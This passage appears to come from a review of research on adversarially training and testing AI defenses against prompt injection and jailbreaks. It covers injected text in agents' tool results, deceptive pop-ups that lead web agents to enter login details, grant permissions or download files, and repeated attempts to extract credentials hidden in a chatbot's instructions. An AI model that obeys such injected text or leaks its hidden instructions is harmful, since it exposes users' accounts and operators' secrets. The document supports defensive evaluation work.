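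They show that this game has a unique Nash equilibrium if each player can choose the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. Each player is also penalized for moving away from its starting model, which makes its best response unique. Real networks can't choose these probabilities separately, because the same parameters determine all the answers. The ideal defender's answer also depends on whether the original request was harmful, which a real defender has to infer from the rewritten request alone, like the receiver in a signaling game.

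In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium. It requires the defender's answer to be a best response to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker would never send. They define an answer as unsafe if it gives the defender a negative payoff, and assume the defender can always respond safely, for example by refusing. They prove that the defender then never gives an unsafe answer at equilibrium, because a safe one would have a higher payoff. The theorem doesn't show how close a trained model gets to this equilibrium, which Wen and colleagues call generally intractable to compute exactly.

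Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, train agents that use tools to do tasks such as banking and shopping. The attacker can insert text into the results of several tools during one task and adjust later insertions after seeing how the agent reacts. The agent's payoff is 1 if it finishes the task safely, −0.2 if it stays safe but doesn't finish, and −1 if the attack succeeds. The paper states no equilibrium guarantee.

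Under these payoffs, continuing can be better than giving up even when an agent is more likely than not to fall for the attack. Suppose an agent that continues falls for the attack with probability q and otherwise finishes the task safely. Continuing then yields 1 − 2q on average, which is more than the −0.2 for giving up whenever q is below 60%. An agent faces this choice when it is unsure, but not when it can recognize and ignore the inserted text.

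The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded before and after training. The tests differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Guarantee | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | Unique Nash equilibrium for idealized players | 31.6% → 4.7% | 45–62% → 7–25% |
| Wen and colleagues | Safe answers at a subgame perfect equilibrium | 36.5% → 2.3% | 44–75% → 11–55% |
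| Zhang and colleagues | None | 13.1% → 0.4% | 41.3% → 0.2% |

The ranges in the first two rows cover several established attacks, which the researchers ran directly against each model. The 0.2% in the last row was measured against the researchers' own attacker. In an outside benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, their success rate fell from 37.4% to 14.1%.

Making models safer sometimes made them less useful. In one test using harmless requests that resembled attacks, a version of Llama 3.1 trained by Paulus and colleagues complied with only 70% of the requests, compared with 99% before the training.

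### How much the moving opponent contributes

Each group also ran its method with parts removed, and not all the results show a clear benefit from training the attacker. When Paulus and colleagues kept the attacker fixed, the success rate on their main test of fixed attacks rose only from 4.7% to 5.1%, although it nearly doubled on another, from 8.5% to 16.6%. The rate on the main test rose much more, to 19.9%, when they stopped using a running average of recent versions of each model to generate training examples. They suggest that averaging keeps each model from adjusting too much to the other's latest changes.

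Wen and colleagues found that a defender trained against a fixed attacker resisted more attacks, but refused more harmless requests, than one trained against an attacker that was also learning. On one test, attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against the first defender and 19.8% against the second. On another, the first complied with 81% of harmless requests and the second with 95%.

In the tool-using agents, joint training accounted for only part of the improvement. Adaptive attacks succeeded 31.0% of the time after training on fixed attacks and 28.1% after joint training, or 25.8% if both players also faced earlier opponents. The rate dropped to 0.2% only after a last stage that trained the agent on examples of stronger models completing tasks safely under attack. Zhang and colleagues then varied the starting model for this stage and the attacks under which they collected the examples.

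| Agent before the last stage | Examples collected under fixed attacks | Examples collected under the trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Joint training | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Joint training therefore helped twice, by providing a better starting point and by producing attackers that made the examples more useful.

Zhang and colleagues also did half of the equilibrium check by freezing the finished agent and continuing to train the attacker, whose success rate never rose above 0.6%. But this attacker had the same underlying model as the agent, and an attacker built on a different model might find other weaknesses. When four saved attackers had two attempts each at every task, at least one attempt succeeded on 5% of tasks.

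Wen and colleagues paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training and found that the results stabilized, which they describe as reaching an equilibrium. The equilibrium can't hold against all attackers, since one outside attack still succeeded 55% of the time.

### Why a fixed test set overstates detection

A fixed test measures a detector's average detection rate over previously collected attacks, while an adaptive attacker looks for the attack with the lowest detection rate. If a detector always catches nine kinds of attack and never catches a tenth, it scores 90% on an even mix and 0% against an attacker who has found the tenth. The lowest rate can't be higher than the average, so an attacker who can use any attack in the test set and searches enough does at least as well as the test suggests, and usually better.

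After Zhang and colleagues' agent was trained on fixed attacks, 5.0% of fixed attacks and 31.0% of adaptive ones succeeded against it. The fixed-attack result alone would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

The gap also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 250 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. A short test can therefore make a defense look secure when an attacker who keeps trying would almost certainly get through.

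An adaptive test can also overstate security, because it includes only the attacks that the testers thought of or found by searching. Failing to find a successful attack doesn't prove that a detector has no weaknesses. DataSentinel passed its own adaptive tests a few months before another group found an attack that it mostly failed to detect.

The history of image detectors shows why independent tests matter. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined ten published detectors of altered images and bypassed all of them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues have since bypassed 12 language-model defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Zhan and colleagues tested eight defenses against prompt injection and bypassed them all.

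### Web agents

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defenses for two kinds of agents that use websites on someone's behalf. One kind sees only screenshots, while the other also reads a list of the page's buttons and links. For each kind, the researchers built 180 web pages with misleading pop-ups and ran each page three times. An attack succeeded if the agent entered login details, granted a permission or downloaded a file before the defense stopped it.

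The adaptive attacker knew how each defense worked but not its parameters, and had up to 10 attempts per page to adjust the pop-up. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Defense | Agent with page elements: fixed | Agent with page elements: adaptive | Screenshot agent: fixed | Screenshot agent: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | – | 92% | – |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87% | 92% | 92% | 96% |
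| SnapGuard, which analyzes screenshots | 16% | 81% | 24% | 78% |
| DeAction, which compares actions with the user's task | 70% | 74% | 61% | 88% |
| Examples of refusing, added to the agent's prompt | 91% | 95% | 37% | 70% |
| Average of all defenses tested | 81% | 92% | 78% | 92% |

Most of these defenses failed even against fixed attacks. Several had reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero on an older benchmark, whose pop-ups stated the harmful request openly. In the new pages, the visible text looked ordinary and a screenshot didn't show where a button led, so a defense given only the screenshot lacked the information to judge the button.

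SnapGuard did well on fixed attacks partly by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on image complexity, which plain borders in the screenshots often set off. The check responded to the appearance of the test pages rather than the deception, so it stopped working when the attacker changed how the pages looked.

DeAction kept more of its protection when the attack required the agent to grant a permission. Even after attackers adapted, such attacks succeeded 43% of the time against the agent that reads page elements. An attacker can reword a pop-up, but granting a permission still doesn't fit a task such as finding the cheapest television. However, DeAction also raised many false alarms, interrupting 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages for the same agent and 5 of 60 for the screenshot agent.

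The researchers also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, which reduced the attacks' success rate to zero for both agents. But its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for the screenshot agent and 77% for the other. Attack success rates against the original detector are the same in this comparison as in the test with fixed attacks, so the attacker doesn't seem to have had a chance to adapt to the retrained version.

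### False alarms that ordinary tests miss

Standard tests can overstate a detector's performance even without an adaptive attacker. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) evaluated seven prompt-injection detectors on fixed attacks and several kinds of harmless text. One detector had an F-measure above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects.

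Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so the figure doesn't describe everyday traffic. It could still matter a great deal to a security company, because most of the company's alarms would be false if attacks were rare.

Shire and Kim trained three kinds of detector themselves and tried every threshold, but none of the detectors reached an F-measure of 0.95 while flagging fewer than 10% of the difficult harmless prompts. Adding examples of such prompts to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same way, but many remained on prompts from public collections. Like retraining on past attacks, retraining on past false alarms can therefore fail to generalize to new inputs.

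### A filter outside the model

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested whether users could extract secrets from a chatbot. They put three made-up credentials in the hidden instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and turned off the model's built-in safety filters. An attacker model made 10 attempts per round and used the results to plan the next. The researchers scored each leak from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each credential and smaller amounts for other parts of the hidden instructions.

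After 25 rounds, no defense had failed completely, though most had begun to leak. In longer tests of up to 500 rounds, five defenses failed, meaning they scored at least 0.9.

| Defense | Round in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the hidden instructions | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the hidden instructions above the user's | 247 |
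| Repeating the security rules at the start and end | 277 |
| Filtering the model's output | Never |
| All of these together | Never |

Scores usually stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped, so a test that ended a few rounds before the jump would have shown no sign of it.

The output filter is ordinary program code that blocks any answer containing text from the hidden instructions. It leaked nothing in repeated tests of 500 rounds, alone or with the other defenses. (The paper reports 15,000 attacks in total, but six runs of 5,000 would be 30,000.) The filter applies the same rule no matter what the attacker writes or persuades the model to do.

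This result needs some caution because the filter and the scoring both looked for exact text, so a credential that came out in another form could have escaped both. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, a company that sells tools for checking such defenses and that the paper recommends. An exact filter works only if the defender can list in advance what must not get out. It can block a password, but it can't recognize every harmful answer or stop an agent from buying the wrong product.

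Deep and colleagues conclude that every defense relying on the model eventually broke. But when they combined all the defenses except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything. The highest score was 0.1, and a single credential would have scored 0.3, so no credentials leaked. Several weak defenses together can apparently delay an attacker for much longer than any one of them alone, at least within 500 rounds.

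The choice of attacker also affects how secure a model appears. In tests by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, fewer than 1% of adaptive attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, but the attacker had trained against a much smaller model. In tests by Deep and colleagues, an attacker that adapted to GPT-5.4 itself extracted all three credentials within 10 rounds, with the model's default safety settings on and no added defense. The tasks differed, so the attacker's training may explain only part of the gap.
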